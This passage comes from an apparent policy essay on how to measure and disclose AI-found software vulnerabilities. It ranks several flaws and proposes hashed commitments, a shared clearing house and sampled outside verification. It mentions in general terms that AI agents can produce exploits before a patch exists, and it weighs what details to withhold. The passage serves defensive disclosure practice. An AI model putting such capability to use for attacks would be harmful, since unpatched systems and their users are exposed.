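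The order of the next two is less certain. The WPIDE flaw ranks above the OpenBSD flaw because it lets an attacker send commands to a website, while the OpenBSD flaw can only crash a machine and its maintainers had fixed it before the announcement. If most WPIDE users have updated and most OpenBSD users haven't, the OpenBSD flaw should rank higher. The CRISPR-like system comes last because nobody has shown that it creates any danger.

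The Burst Statistics flaw was 15 days old when PRISM found it, so it would rank last of the five by age. It has the strongest claim to rank first by risk, because it is the only one with known attacks. Daily Security Review's *Burst Statistics CVE-2026-8181 Under Mass Exploitation* reports that Wordfence blocked more than 7,400 attacks on it in one day. Blocked attacks don't show how many unprotected sites were compromised, and finding the flaw early probably kept that number down.

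### "Disclosure rules hide the data"

Finders can't describe a flaw in detail before maintainers fix it, but most of the capability measures don't need those details. A company can leave the programs unnamed and still publish its total spending, the number of runs, the number of reports and the share of reports that outsiders confirmed.

Some of the other measures have to wait for a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents, given only a rough idea of the problem, found an exploit before the public patch was available. Naming the component or the kind of flaw could therefore be enough to help an attacker. Until there is a patch, finders should withhold search-effort figures for named components and give exposure in broad bands, such as "over a million systems".

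Hashes can stop finders from changing the record before they publish it. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the underlying document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. For anything reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. Such a promise works better if someone outside the company checks it and the hash covers the full list of findings.

Rediscovery is harder to measure while reports are secret, because each company knows only its own list. A shared clearing house could compare the lists. Faisal reports that Anthropic and Google coordinated the EDK II disclosure through Akrites, which the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation set up in 2026 for flaws found by AI. If finders sent all their reports to such a body, it could publish the share of duplicates each quarter without identifying any flaw. It would also become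 an attractive target for attackers, so it should delete the details once it has matched the reports.

### "Small developers can't afford the tests"

The easiest measures require only honest record-keeping. A reporter who claims only to have found one flaw can record the hours spent, the models used and the other plugins tried, but someone who claims that a new system is better than its rivals should compare it with them.

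A baseline comparison roughly doubles the computing bill. For the search that found more than 300 plugin flaws, it would add another $6,000 in model costs, plus the time to check the second system's reports. Outside reviewers can check a random sample instead of every report. If they check 50 and confirm 45, the share of all reports that are valid is probably between 78% and 97%. That takes 50 hours at an hour per report, and the finder should pay for them so that the cost doesn't fall on maintainers.

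No small company can run an eight-week laboratory trial with 640 people, and few can build a realistic company network for a model to attack. Public institutes such as AISI are better placed to run these tests, and until they do, a small developer can write "unknown" in the table. Large companies would then have an advertising advantage, because they could fill in more of it.

Shared tests would reduce that advantage. CERT/CC or a similar body could maintain frozen copies of several programs, some with planted flaws, and keep the answers private. A small developer would then pay only to run its system on those programs.
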